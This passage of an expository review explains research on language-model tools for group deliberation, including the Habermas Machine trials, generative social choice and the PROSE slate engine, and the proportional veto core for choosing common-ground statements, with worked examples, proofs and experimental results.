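The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. The asylum result matters most politically, because a position with minority support ended with a narrow majority. On the remaining four questions (Brexit, the retirement age, free childcare and the value of the internet), the researchers did not find a reliable shift. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler, in a 2025 talk, described the shifts as small but significant and said that deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected.

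When many separate groups move the same way, the cause could be good arguments that come up in each group or a bias in the model that writes all their statements. Four of the five shifts were towards positions more common on the British left, and the one on national pride was towards a position more common on the right. The researchers tested for bias by checking whether groups moved further towards agreement with a claim when more of their statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was positive (0.11, standard error 0.07), so the test doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The test also measures only position, so it could miss influence through the arguments the model selects or leaves out. The assembly had no comparison group that discussed these questions without the machine, and some people might have changed their minds just from writing about prisons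 for five minutes and reading what others thought.

### Larger groups and other countries

Tessler and colleagues see no reason why their results should be specific to the UK, but acknowledge that they don't know whether the results would hold elsewhere. Later research has reused the trial data without adding participants. Blair and Larson generated new statements from the trial's opinions, and Delemazure analysed its rankings. Working in a much harsher conflict, Konya and colleagues produced statements that won support from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, but they did not use a personalised reward model.

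*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany about the use of AI in deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The respondents did not read any AI-written statements, so the survey doesn't contradict the UK ratings. But it suggests that sceptics would be more likely to stay away from a real process. The UK trials could not detect this problem, and neither the reward model nor the voting rule can give weight to people who never write an opinion.

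The trials also used groups of no more than five. A model with a long enough context window could read a thousand opinions, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in a group that size might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then repeating the process with clusters of ten tables and finally with the clusters themselves. Members could check the statement at each level, although a minority view could also disappear at each level. A larger group doesn't reduce each participant's work. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would extend the machine's approach from predicting how a person would vote to predicting what they would say.

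## Generative social choice and proportional sets of statements

The Habermas Machine selects a single statement, so a minority's demands are included only if they fit in that statement. Fish and colleagues' generative social choice approach instead gives a group of $n$ people a slate of $k$ statements, each representing an equal share of the group. It aims for any large enough set of people who agree on something to find a statement they like on the slate.

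The work consists of a proof that a certain procedure achieves this aim if a language model answers two kinds of query perfectly, and tests of how close a real model comes to doing so.

### Six people and two statements

Suppose a town asks six residents about cars in its centre. Each resident rates three statements from 0 to 6 by how well the statement captures their view.

| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Mean |
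|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the centre to all cars | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| B: Close it, but exempt disabled drivers and deliveries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2.8 |
| C: The centre should be safe and pleasant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the town can publish only one statement, B won't be chosen. A has the highest mean and beats each of the others by 4 to 2 in a majority vote. The minimum and the product both select C, which nobody objects to but which settles nothing. Either way, the published statement omits the exemption that Persons 5 and 6 want.

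The town can also publish two statements, each representing three people. Fish and colleagues' procedure first picks the statement with the highest third-best rating, because three people all rate it at least that high. The third-best rating is 6 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the procedure picks A. Persons 1 to 3, who like A most, are now represented and leave the pool. Among Persons 4, 5 and 6, the third-best rating is 0 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the second statement is B.

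The procedure counts person 4 towards B, although they rate A one point higher, because A already represents its full share of three people.

### The two queries

The example starts from a finished table of ratings. A real process starts with neither the statements nor the ratings, so Fish and colleagues query a language model for both.

The discriminative query, $\text{DISC}(i,\alpha)$, returns person $i$'s utility for statement $\alpha$, written $u_i(\alpha)$. In practice, it predicts the rating that the person would give, as a personalised reward model does.

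The generative query, $\text{GEN}(S,r)$, takes a set of people $S$ and a number $r$, and returns the statement with the highest $r$-th best utility in that set:

$$\text{GEN}(S,r)=\arg\max_{\alpha}\ \bigl(r\text{-th highest value of } u_i(\alpha) \text{ among } i\in S\bigr)$$

The search covers every possible statement, not just a batch of drafts. In the example, $\text{GEN}(\{1,\ldots,6\},3)$ returns A. A perfect answer requires identifying the three people in the set who can agree most strongly and writing the best text for them. No language model is guaranteed to do that, so the proofs assume the query is answered perfectly, and the experiments test an approximation.

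### Balanced justified representation

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. A slate satisfies it if there is a way to match every person to one statement, with each statement matched to $n/k$ people (rounded up or down), so that no group has a justified complaint. A group $S$ has a justified complaint if there is a statement $\alpha$, on or off the slate, and a utility level $\theta$ such that

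$$|S|\ \ge\ \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha)\ \ge\ \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))\ <\ \theta \quad\text{for every } i\in S,$$

where $\omega(i)$ is the statement matched to person $i$. In words, the group is large enough to deserve a statement, everybody in it would rate some statement at least $\theta$, and everybody in it rates their own assigned statement lower than that. If even one member is already at that level, the group has no complaint.

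The equal shares prevent a slate from satisfying everyone while misrepresenting how many people hold each view. Suppose two of three people share a view and the slate has three places. One statement for the pair and two for the third person would give everyone a statement they like, but a third of the population would get two thirds of the slate. Balanced matching rules this out because one of the pair would be matched to a statement they dislike.

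The common level $\theta$ weakens the guarantee. A stronger version would allow a complaint whenever everybody in a large enough group preferred some other statement to their own. Fish and colleagues show that a slate meeting this stronger guarantee may not exist. In the counterexample, three people rate three statements as follows, and three others have the same pattern of preferences over three different statements, which the first three people rate 0.

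| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The slate has three places for six people, so one of the two trios gets at most one statement. If that statement is α, Persons 2 and 3 would both prefer β, and two people are enough to deserve a statement. If it is β or γ, a pair would likewise prefer a different statement.

The definition uses the same $\theta$ for everybody, so it still compares one person's ratings with another's. But it doesn't use the sizes of the gaps between ratings, so stretching the scale in the same way for everyone changes nothing. Fish and colleagues label every point on their scale, from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", which should help people use it in the same way.

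### Why the procedure works

The general procedure repeats the steps of the town example $k$ times. If $n$ is divisible by $k$, each round goes as follows:

1. Ask for $\text{GEN}(S, n/k)$, where $S$ is everyone still in the pool, and add the statement to the slate.
2. Use the discriminative query to predict how each person in the pool would rate it.
3. Match the $n/k$ people with the highest ratings to the statement and remove them from the pool.

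No group can end up with a justified complaint. Suppose that at least $n/k$ people would all rate some statement α′ at $\theta$ or higher, and consider the first round in which the procedure removes any of them. They were all still in the pool at the start of that round, so the generative query could have returned α′, whose $(n/k)$-th best rating was at least $\theta$. The statement it did return has an $(n/k)$-th best rating at least as high, so the $n/k$ people removed in that round all rate their statement at $\theta$ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group and has no complaint, which means the group as a whole has no justified complaint.

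The guarantee protects only groups of at least $n/k$ people. In the town example, Persons 5 and 6 are one person short of this threshold, and two paraphrases of A would also have satisfied the definition if A, B and C were the only positions available. The procedure still chose B because it removes satisfied people before choosing the next statement, and Person 4 found B acceptable. Adding statements to the slate lowers the threshold. With three statements instead of two, a pair would be large enough, and the definition itself would protect Persons 5 and 6.

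### More people than a prompt can hold

A generative query has to put every person's opinion into a prompt, which becomes impractical for large populations. Querying smaller groups can fail badly. Fish and colleagues' result implies that, for 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people, no matter how many queries it makes. In the population used in their proof, any 16 people have a niche statement that only they like, so the queries can keep returning niche statements and never the one that everybody likes.

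Real opinions are unlikely to be so disorderly. If they vary along a limited number of dimensions, the procedure can run the generative query on a random sample instead. Fish and colleagues measure the complexity of opinion by its VC dimension, $d$, a concept from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of people for which every possible subset has a statement that appeals to that subset and not to the rest. If people and statements are points in a three-dimensional space of opinion, and people prefer nearby statements, $d$ is 4. The required sample size is proportional to

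$$k^4\left(d+\log\frac{k}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a national process needs no larger a sample than a city's. But $k^4$ is already 625 for a slate of five, so the sample would probably have to include thousands of people. The result makes large processes possible in principle, but it offers little help to one with a few hundred participants.

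### Predicting ratings on abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy in August 2024. (An earlier version of their paper reported a pilot on chatbot personalisation.) They recruited 100 US residents through the survey platform Prolific, matched to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants answered four open questions about how often they thought about abortion, whether it should be legal, where their beliefs came from and which cases they found difficult. They then summarised their position in three sentences, rated five example statements from 0 to 6, and explained each rating. The median participant took 26 minutes.

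OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered both kinds of query without fine-tuning. For the discriminative query, the researchers prompted the model with a participant's answers and ratings and had it predict the next rating. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which produced fewer ties than taking the most likely rating.

To measure accuracy, they hid one of each person's five ratings at a time and had the model predict it from the other four. The average error was 0.93 points. When two hidden ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did nearly as well (83.3%) when both ratings were of the same statement by different people, so it wasn't just learning which statements were popular.

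This is good accuracy for an untrained predictor, but the test was fairly easy. The five examples took clearly different positions, and the model had already seen the participant's ratings of the other four. Telling similar statements apart is harder, and this matters when a system chooses among drafts. The errors were concentrated where the true ratings were close together.

The generative query was more difficult because GPT-4o could write a statement for a given set of people but was poor at finding which people in a large pool could agree. Fish and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks. GPT-4o rated how well each of 50 points from the responses fitted each participant, and a standard clustering algorithm used the ratings to group participants with similar views. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each group, with instructions to satisfy the group's least satisfied member. The discriminative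 query scored these statements, and the best one went on the slate.

To check the writing step, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four and compared a generated statement with the four texts the members had written. The generated statement had the highest minimum rating of the five in 61.1% of groups, and the best of four generated statements beat all the members' texts in 79.0%. If the generated text were no better than a participant's, the first figure would be 20%. But the ratings were predicted, because the participants never saw the statements, and in the second comparison the researchers used the same predictor to choose the best statement and to judge it.

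### How well the slate represented a new sample

The final slate had three statements supporting legal abortion, one opposing it in most cases, and one in between. The in-between statement supported allowing abortion if the mother's life is in danger or after rape or incest, and called for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

The three statements in favour of legal abortion are very similar, each describing abortion as a woman's own decision and a matter of healthcare. Proportionality requires this repetition when about 60% of people share a position. When the researchers sorted the 100 participants by their favourite example statement, dividing people with tied favourites between statements, 59.7 fell under the two that supported legal abortion most clearly. About eight preferred legal abortion in the first trimester and restrictions afterwards. No statement on the slate takes that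 position, and eight people are well short of the 20 needed to claim one.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate and a baseline slate that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original responses. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the mean rating.

| | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of own statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
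| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

These high ratings came from people whose opinions the system had never read. By comparison, the mean rating across all participants and all ten statements was only 2.74. The 20 people matched to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three statements in favour, so it would have been hard to satisfy both groups with a single statement.

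Much of this success seems to come from offering five statements instead of one, because the single prompt did almost as well. The matching also raises both slates' scores, since it uses the ratings themselves to decide which statement represents each person. The full procedure does better on every line of the table, but the means differ by only 0.16 points.

The last row is the closest the study comes to testing the guarantee on real ratings. For each slate, the researchers looked for the largest group of people who would all rate a statement from the other slate at some level that none of them gave their own statement. A violation needs 20 people, and the largest group had five for the researchers' slate and nine for the baseline. This check covers only five alternative statements, while the definition covers every possible one. Fish and colleagues say they cannot conclusively establish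 whether their slate meets the guarantee.

### A budget of words

Fixing a slate at five statements does not limit its length, and someone has to choose that number before knowing how many positions there are. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the slate's total length instead of the number of statements. A group with a given share of the people controls the same share of the words. If 80 people have a budget of 160 words, each controls two words, and a 20-word statement needs ten supporters.

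The generative query takes a set of people, a level of approval and a maximum length, and returns the statement that the most people would approve at that level. Starting at the highest level, the procedure generates statements of various lengths and predicts who would approve each one. It adds the most approved statement if its supporters have enough allotted words between them to cover its length. The people whose words are used then leave the pool, along with those words. When no statement of any length has enough support, the procedure lowers the level of approval and tries again. A large group can support one long statement or split into factions with a short one each, and nobody has to fix the number of statements in advance.

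### What happens to the guarantee when predictions are wrong

The proof for the original procedure assumes perfect answers. With a real language model, the slate is proportional to the ratings the model predicts, which may differ from people's actual ratings. If the model consistently underestimates how much some group would like a statement, that group can have a justified complaint that the procedure never detects.

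Boehmer and colleagues work out how much of the guarantee survives. They describe the errors with four numbers:

- $\beta$ is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- $\delta$ is how far the generative query may fall short in the level of approval.
- $\gamma$ is the share of the possible supporters that its statement is sure to attract.
- $\mu$ reflects GPT-4o's tendency to write less than the limit allows, so that it effectively searches only among shorter statements.

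With perfect queries, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are 0, and $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are 1. Otherwise, a group may still have a complaint, but not if it is at least

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$$

times the normal size and every member's assigned statement falls more than $2\beta+\delta$ points below the level they could all have had.

The prediction error counts twice because the model can underrate a good statement and overrate a poor one. Suppose that predictions can be wrong by one point. The members of a group would all rate a good statement 5, but the model predicts 4. They would rate a poor statement 2 or 3, and for those who would rate it 3, the model also predicts 4. Since the two predictions for these members are the same, the procedure may give them the poor statement, which they would rate two points lower than the good one. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on $2\beta+\delta$,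 and that their result for group size is close to the best possible.

The protection weakens quickly. If $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 1, and $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are both 0.85, a group that would normally need 20 members needs 28, and it is protected only against losing more than three points on a scale from 1 to 6. Because $\beta$ is the worst error for any person and statement, it can be much larger than the average error, which was 0.93 in the abortion study. If just one prediction could be wrong by three points, $2\beta$ would be 6, which is more than the scale's five-point range, so the guarantee would rule out nothing.

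The bound describes the worst case. In simulations with 60 artificial people and random errors, the violations were much smaller than the bound allows. Across 100 simulated populations, the full procedure never violated the original, exact guarantee when queries were exact. But with the error sizes in the example above, 45 of the 100 slates violated it, and with larger errors all of them did.

### PROSE

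Boehmer and colleagues' working system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), uses the November 2024 version of GPT-4o for both queries. Fish and colleagues' version required a long survey with example ratings, whereas PROSE needs only some text from each person, such as a product review or a website comment.

The preference predictor combines two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how far the person would accept what the statement says, and specificity measures how many details of the person's opinion appear in it:

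$$\text{utility} = \text{agreement} - \frac{6-\text{specificity}}{5}$$

A statement that includes none of a person's details therefore loses one point. The researchers added this penalty because they noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements highly. Without it, the system might have filled its slates with statements like "The centre should be safe and pleasant."

To save money, PROSE tries only 12 or 17 lengths, depending on the dataset. The theorem about imperfect queries assumes that the system tries every length up to the full budget, so the theorem wouldn't apply exactly as stated even if the sizes of the errors were known.

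The tests used four datasets. Three came from online drug reviews and had 80 reviewers each, with a budget of 160 words. Two of these covered the same contraceptive pill, one with all star ratings equally common and the other with mostly extreme ratings, and the third covered a weight-loss drug. The fourth dataset had 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a budget of 164 words. The researchers selected the reviews and suggestions so that opinions would be varied but overlapping, because in the original weight-loss data, for example, more than 70% of reviewers gave the drug 9 or 10 out of 10.

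They compared PROSE with four alternatives. Two were single prompts to GPT-4o, one with everybody's text and one with only the topic. A third grouped people by the similarity of their texts and wrote one statement per group. The last, PROSE-UnitCost, followed Fish and colleagues in choosing five statements with no limit on their length. The table gives people's mean utility for their assigned statement, on a scale from 1 to 6, and, in brackets, the share of 100 alternative statements that would have given some group a justified complaint.

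| Method | Pill, all ratings | Pill, mostly extremes | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE-UnitCost | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Prompt with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Prompt with topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

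PROSE had the highest mean utility and the fewest violations on all four datasets. It beat PROSE-UnitCost, whose slates were two to three times as long, partly because PROSE-UnitCost's five statements weren't enough to cover the range of opinion. Boehmer and colleagues describe the gains in mean utility as statistically significant and between 10% and 40%, but for the weight-loss drug the gain was only about 6% over PROSE-UnitCost (p = 0.22) and 8% over the prompt that contained no reviews (p = 0.053).

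### A language model as the judge

The biggest weakness of these results is that no people rated the slates. Boehmer and colleagues could not reach the reviewers, so they used GPT-4o again to score the slates, with a different prompt that made it reason step by step about what each statement left out or contradicted. They changed the prompt because PROSE selects statements that its own predictor scores highly, so judging the results with the same predictor would have given PROSE an unfair advantage.

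The researchers checked both predictors against real votes from 51 people in the Bowling Green consultation. For 84% of these people, each predictor gave a higher average score to five comments the person had voted for than to five they had voted against. Averaging over five comments makes this an easier test than predicting a single vote. The researchers also measured the gap between the two averages for each person. The correlation between the two predictors' gaps was only 0.13, which the researchers take as evidence that the judge is independent of PROSE. But both predictors are meant to measure the same preferences, so such a low correlation also suggests that at least one of them is a poor guide to how strongly a person prefers one comment to another.

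The comparison is biased in both directions. The judge matched people to the statements in the two single-prompt slates in the most favourable way, while PROSE kept its own matching. Giving PROSE the same advantage would typically have raised its mean by about 15%. However, the test for violations drew its 100 alternative statements from those PROSE had generated during its run. PROSE had already considered these statements and passed over most of them, so they were less likely to reveal its mistakes than the other methods' mistakes.

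The slates are choppy. The one for Bowling Green has 19 statements, six of them about traffic, and includes "Fund arts education now." One of the drug slates ends with the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues explain that, at a high level of approval, a longer consensus statement narrowly fails to get enough support, but a short one that pleases a few people succeeds, and those people leave the pool. When the procedure lowers the level, the longer statement lacks the support it would have had if they had stayed. Each person ends up with a statement that is predicted to suit them well, but the slate contains several fragments of what could have been one position.

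### Faster slates and real votes

PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes per dataset and processed up to 25.4 million tokens to represent at most 80 people. That is acceptable for a public consultation, but not for a chatbot that has to answer at once. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study such a chatbot. When a user asks a contentious question, it queries language-model simulations of members of the public and bases its answer on their replies. Querying a thousand simulations would take too long, so the system has to pick perhaps ten whose views represent the rest.

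Kraiczy and colleagues' selection rule gives every person an equal budget and gradually lowers the approval threshold, much as PROSE does. But it chooses among the simulated people's own replies, so the method doesn't write consensus statements. They also use a different standard of fairness, which applies to groups instead of matching each person to one statement. A group large enough to deserve three places is entitled to three replies that at least one of its members values as highly as a reply they could all have supported. The researchers prove that the number of simulations needs to grow only logarithmically with the population. In tests on political questions and personal advice, their method met this standard more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. They had no human ratings, so the tests measured only how well the chosen replies represented the other simulations.

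Fish and colleagues suggest checking a slate against participants' actual views, an approach they summarise as "trust, but verify". After the system produces a slate, participants vote on it alongside the statements they wrote themselves. The group adopts the slate only if, according to these real ratings, none of those statements gives a large enough group a justified complaint. Otherwise, the organisers can run the process again or choose a proportional slate from the statements people have voted on. This check would catch wrong predictions about a whole camp, as long as somebody in the camp had written down what its members wanted. It can't detect a complaint based on a statement that nobody wrote, and it brings back some of the reading and voting that the predictions were meant to save.

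## The proportional veto core as a definition of common ground

A slate avoids the need for one text that everybody can accept. When a group needs a single statement, systems such as the Habermas Machine use a voting rule to choose it, but Chooi and colleagues argue that nobody has defined what it means for that rule to find common ground. They define a statement as common ground if no group of people has a shared objection strong enough, given the group's size, to block it.

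### Vetoes in proportion to size

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out the underlying idea in 1981. Every group of voters may veto a share of the candidates that matches its share of the electorate. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, introduce it with 100 people and three options:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | a | b | c |
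| 40 | b | c | a |

A majority vote selects option a. That may be right when electing a president, because any other winner would struggle to govern against 60% of the public. But if the options are meeting times, choosing a leaves the hall half empty, and if they are settlements of an armed dispute, a is unlikely to stop the violence.

Formally, with $n$ voters and $m$ candidates, a group $T$ blocks a candidate if there is a set $S$ of other candidates that everybody in $T$ prefers to it, and

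$$\frac{|S|}{m} > 1-\frac{|T|}{n}.$$

The candidates that no group can block form the proportional veto core. In the example, the 40 people all prefer b and c to a. These are two thirds of the candidates, which is more than 1 − 0.4, so the 40 people block a. All 100 people prefer b to c, so together they block c. The 60 people who prefer a to b can't block b, because one third is less than 1 − 0.6, so only b is in the core.

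Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one candidate. In a Habermas Machine group of five with 16 drafts, any one member could block their three lowest-ranked drafts, and two could block a draft if they both preferred the same ten others to it. The protection shrinks with fewer options. When the five members rank only the four finalists, one member can't block anything, and two can block only a statement they both rank last.

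Keeping bad statements off a shortlist is a harder problem. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the core to complete rankings, where a group's objection limits how high a candidate can be placed. It shows that a group may be able to keep each of several candidates out of the top places individually, but unable to stop several of them from appearing there together.

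### Extending the core to endless statements

A language model can write any number of statements, so "a share of the candidates" no longer has an obvious meaning. Chooi and colleagues replace it with a probability. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which the generator draws statements, and let $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(S)$ be the probability that a new draft belongs to the set $S$. A group $T$ blocks a statement $x$ if everybody in $T$ prefers every statement in $S$ to $x$, and

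$$\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(S) > 1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon.$$

The statements that no group can block form the ε-proportional veto core. If ε is 0, a group with 40% of the people can block a statement when they all prefer more than 60% of the generator's possible output to it. If ε is 0.05, they must all prefer more than 65%.

The definition includes a tolerance ε because the exact core can be empty when there are infinitely many possible statements. Suppose the generator produces statement 1 half the time, statement 2 a quarter of the time, statement 3 an eighth of the time and so on, and everyone prefers higher-numbered statements. The whole population then blocks every statement in favour of the next one. With ε at 0.05, the population can't block statement 5, because the chance of generating a better one is only about 3%. Chooi and colleagues prove that, for any ε above 0, a newly generated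 statement is in the ε-core with probability at least ε.

They also score each statement by its critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it. Lower is better, and 0 means the statement is in the exact core. In the meeting-time example, with all three options equally likely, the critical ε is 0 for b, about 0.07 for a and about 0.33 for c.

### Choosing a statement by elimination

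The algorithm for finding such a statement is short:

1. The generator writes a number of statements, τ.
2. The system picks a person at random, who removes their least favourite of the statements that are left.
3. The second step repeats until one statement remains. The same person can be picked more than once.

A small example from Ianovski and Kondratev shows the eliminations at work. Here four people take one turn each, in order:

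| Person | Ranking, best to worst | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, b, c, d, a | a |
| 2 | b, e, c, d, a | d |
| 3 | d, b, e, c, a | c |
| 4 | a, c, d, e, b | b |

Statement e is the only one in the core. Each person has a different first choice, so counting first choices would have produced a four-way tie.

The surviving statement is always in the core for the people and statements sampled. Suppose a group casts four of the ten vetoes on 11 statements. Each veto removes a statement that the member casting it likes less than the survivor. The group's members can therefore all prefer at most six of the 11 statements (55%) to the survivor, since those four and the survivor itself are excluded. To block the survivor, a group with 40% of the vetoes would all have to prefer more than 60% of the statements to it.

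The rest of the proof shows that the sample is a good enough stand-in for the whole population and everything the generator might write. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm uses

$$\tau=\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

statements and one fewer veto. As with the sampling result for slates, the size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the shape of the distribution.

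For an ε of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the formula still gives about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to find the worst of them. Chooi and colleagues offer a version that asks people only to compare two statements at a time, which is easier, but at this size it would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice a personalised reward model would have to make most of them, and the guarantee would then apply to predicted preferences. However, the formula is a worst-case bound, and far smaller samples did well in the experiments.

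### What the lower bounds rule out

Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using these kinds of query can do much better in the worst case. Any such algorithm in that case needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ drafts and $1/\varepsilon^2$ vetoes, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the work.

For the drafts, the proof uses a population split evenly between two statements. The core contains whichever statement the generator writes slightly more often, and identifying it amounts to detecting a slightly biased coin, which takes many tosses. For the vetoes, the generator writes both statements equally often and the population slightly favours one. Finding the exact core for n given people and m given statements also takes many pairwise comparisons, at least nm/2 in some cases.

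These results show that no method using the same queries can be faster in every case. A faster method may still be possible for populations with a clear common position, or if people are asked more informative questions.

For an ε of 0.1, 30 drafts are enough to include a member of the ε-core with 95% probability, and a batch of 16, the size the Habermas Machine uses, includes one at least 81% of the time. Identifying which draft is in the ε-core is harder than generating one.

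### How the voting rules compared

To test the approach, Chooi and colleagues simulated voters with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 815 adult personas, invented profiles with details such as age, job, religion and politics. For each of six US policy topics, they created ten groups of 100 personas. The model wrote one statement on behalf of each persona, then ranked all 100 statements as that persona would.

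The researchers gave the voting rules only part of this information, in samples of 20 people and 20 statements drawn four times from each group. They then calculated the chosen statement's critical ε for the full 100 people and 100 statements. At that size, critical ε changes in steps of 0.01, so any value below 0.01 means that the statement is in the exact core.

To find core statements, they used veto by consumption, a rule from Ianovski and Kondratev. Each statement starts with the same capacity, and all voters simultaneously use up their lowest-ranked remaining statement at the same speed, so the result doesn't depend on who goes first. The table gives the results for abortion and the Electoral College, the US system for electing presidents. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices.

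| Rule | Abortion: mean critical ε | Abortion: in the core | Electoral College: mean critical ε | Electoral College: in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 95% | 0.0000 | 100% |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 88% | 0.0023 | 85% |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 75% | 0.0040 | 78% |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 65% | 0.0233 | 43% |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 45% | 0.0460 | 23% |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 58% | 0.0108 | 71% |

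Across all six topics, the Schulze method chose a core statement in 75% to 88% of runs, and veto by consumption did so in 92% to 100%. When the Schulze method missed the core, it usually missed by a small margin. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, probably because a statement can win when a few people rank it first and most rank it near the bottom.

Veto by consumption was designed to find the core, so it leads on this measure, as expected. The more useful finding is that 20 people and 20 statements were enough to find a statement that was nearly always still in the core with 100 of each.

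The last row of the table also shows that more than half of the abortion statements were in the core, so membership can mean little. Ianovski and Kondratev had found that in elections with random rankings and many voters, the core contains about half the candidates on average. The definition is better at excluding statements than at picking one. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a second rule to choose within the core, such as taking the statement with the highest Borda score.

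### Statements from a prompted language model

The researchers also had a GPT model write a new common-ground statement without a vote. This worked fairly well with mixed groups. Even when the model received only the topic, its statements on abortion had a mean critical ε of 0.0103, about the same as those the Schulze method chose. But a model's version of a reasonable middle position may suit the general public better than a particular group, so the researchers repeated the test with groups of only conservative personas.

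| Method (abortion) | Mixed groups: mean critical ε | Conservative groups: mean critical ε | Conservative groups: in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 90% |
| Model given the topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0% |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0% |
| Model also given rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 3% |
| Model given voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 25% |
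| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 | 34% |

A critical ε of 0.28 is a serious failure. It could mean, for example, that 64% of the group all preferred the same 64% of the statements to the one the model wrote. With progressive groups, the topic-only prompt scored 0.0185 on abortion. The gap between progressive and conservative groups was also wide on the environment, but on healthcare the same prompt did slightly better for conservatives, so the problem depends on the subject as well as the group.

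Asking the model to choose an existing statement gave less consistent results. When it could read all 100 statements, its choices on abortion had a mean critical ε of only 0.0013. When it also received 20 voters' rankings of them, the mean rose to 0.0593, nearly as bad as a random choice. Calculating a voting rule in ordinary code avoids the risk that the model will misuse the extra information.

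### How the generator's habits change the core

The biggest weakness of the definition is that the core depends on how often the generator writes each statement. In the meeting-time example, the core contains only b if all three options are equally likely. If instead each person writes down their favourite, everyone's preferences stay the same, but a now has a probability of 60%, b 40% and c zero. The 60 people who prefer a can now block b, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and the other 40 can no longer block a, so the core contains only a.

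A biased generator can also let a minority decide the result. If 60% of people prefer statement A, 40% prefer statement B, and the generator writes B 65% of the time, the minority can block A but the majority can't block B. Treating rare drafts as fringe positions, as Chooi and colleagues advocate, therefore gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the model and writes its prompt.

Treating every possible statement equally doesn't solve this. Chooi and colleagues imagine positions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 99 people like only position 0 and one person likes only position 1. A uniform distribution over the scale gives those two points no weight, so the definition may exclude the only positions anybody wants. The researchers suggest weighting statements by how much people value them. A system can approximate these weights by picking a random person and writing a statement for that person,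 as in the paper's experiment. With exact weights, a statement is the only one in the core if a clear majority ranks it first and it accounts for more than half of everybody's total utility. This result is reasonable, but the weighting protects minorities less than Moulin's equal weights do.

Researchers who study elections with a fixed list of candidates have found a similar trade-off. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, compares veto cores by their distortion. This measure treats voters and candidates as points in a space and assumes that voters prefer nearby candidates. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the smallest total distance of any candidate. With equal weights on $m$ candidates, the core's distortion is $2m-1$, or 31 for a batch of 16. Weighting candidates by their first-place votes reduces it to 3, the lowest that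 any rule without randomness can guarantee, but shifts power towards the majority. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a range of rules between these two, which weight candidates by how many voters rank them in their top $k$.

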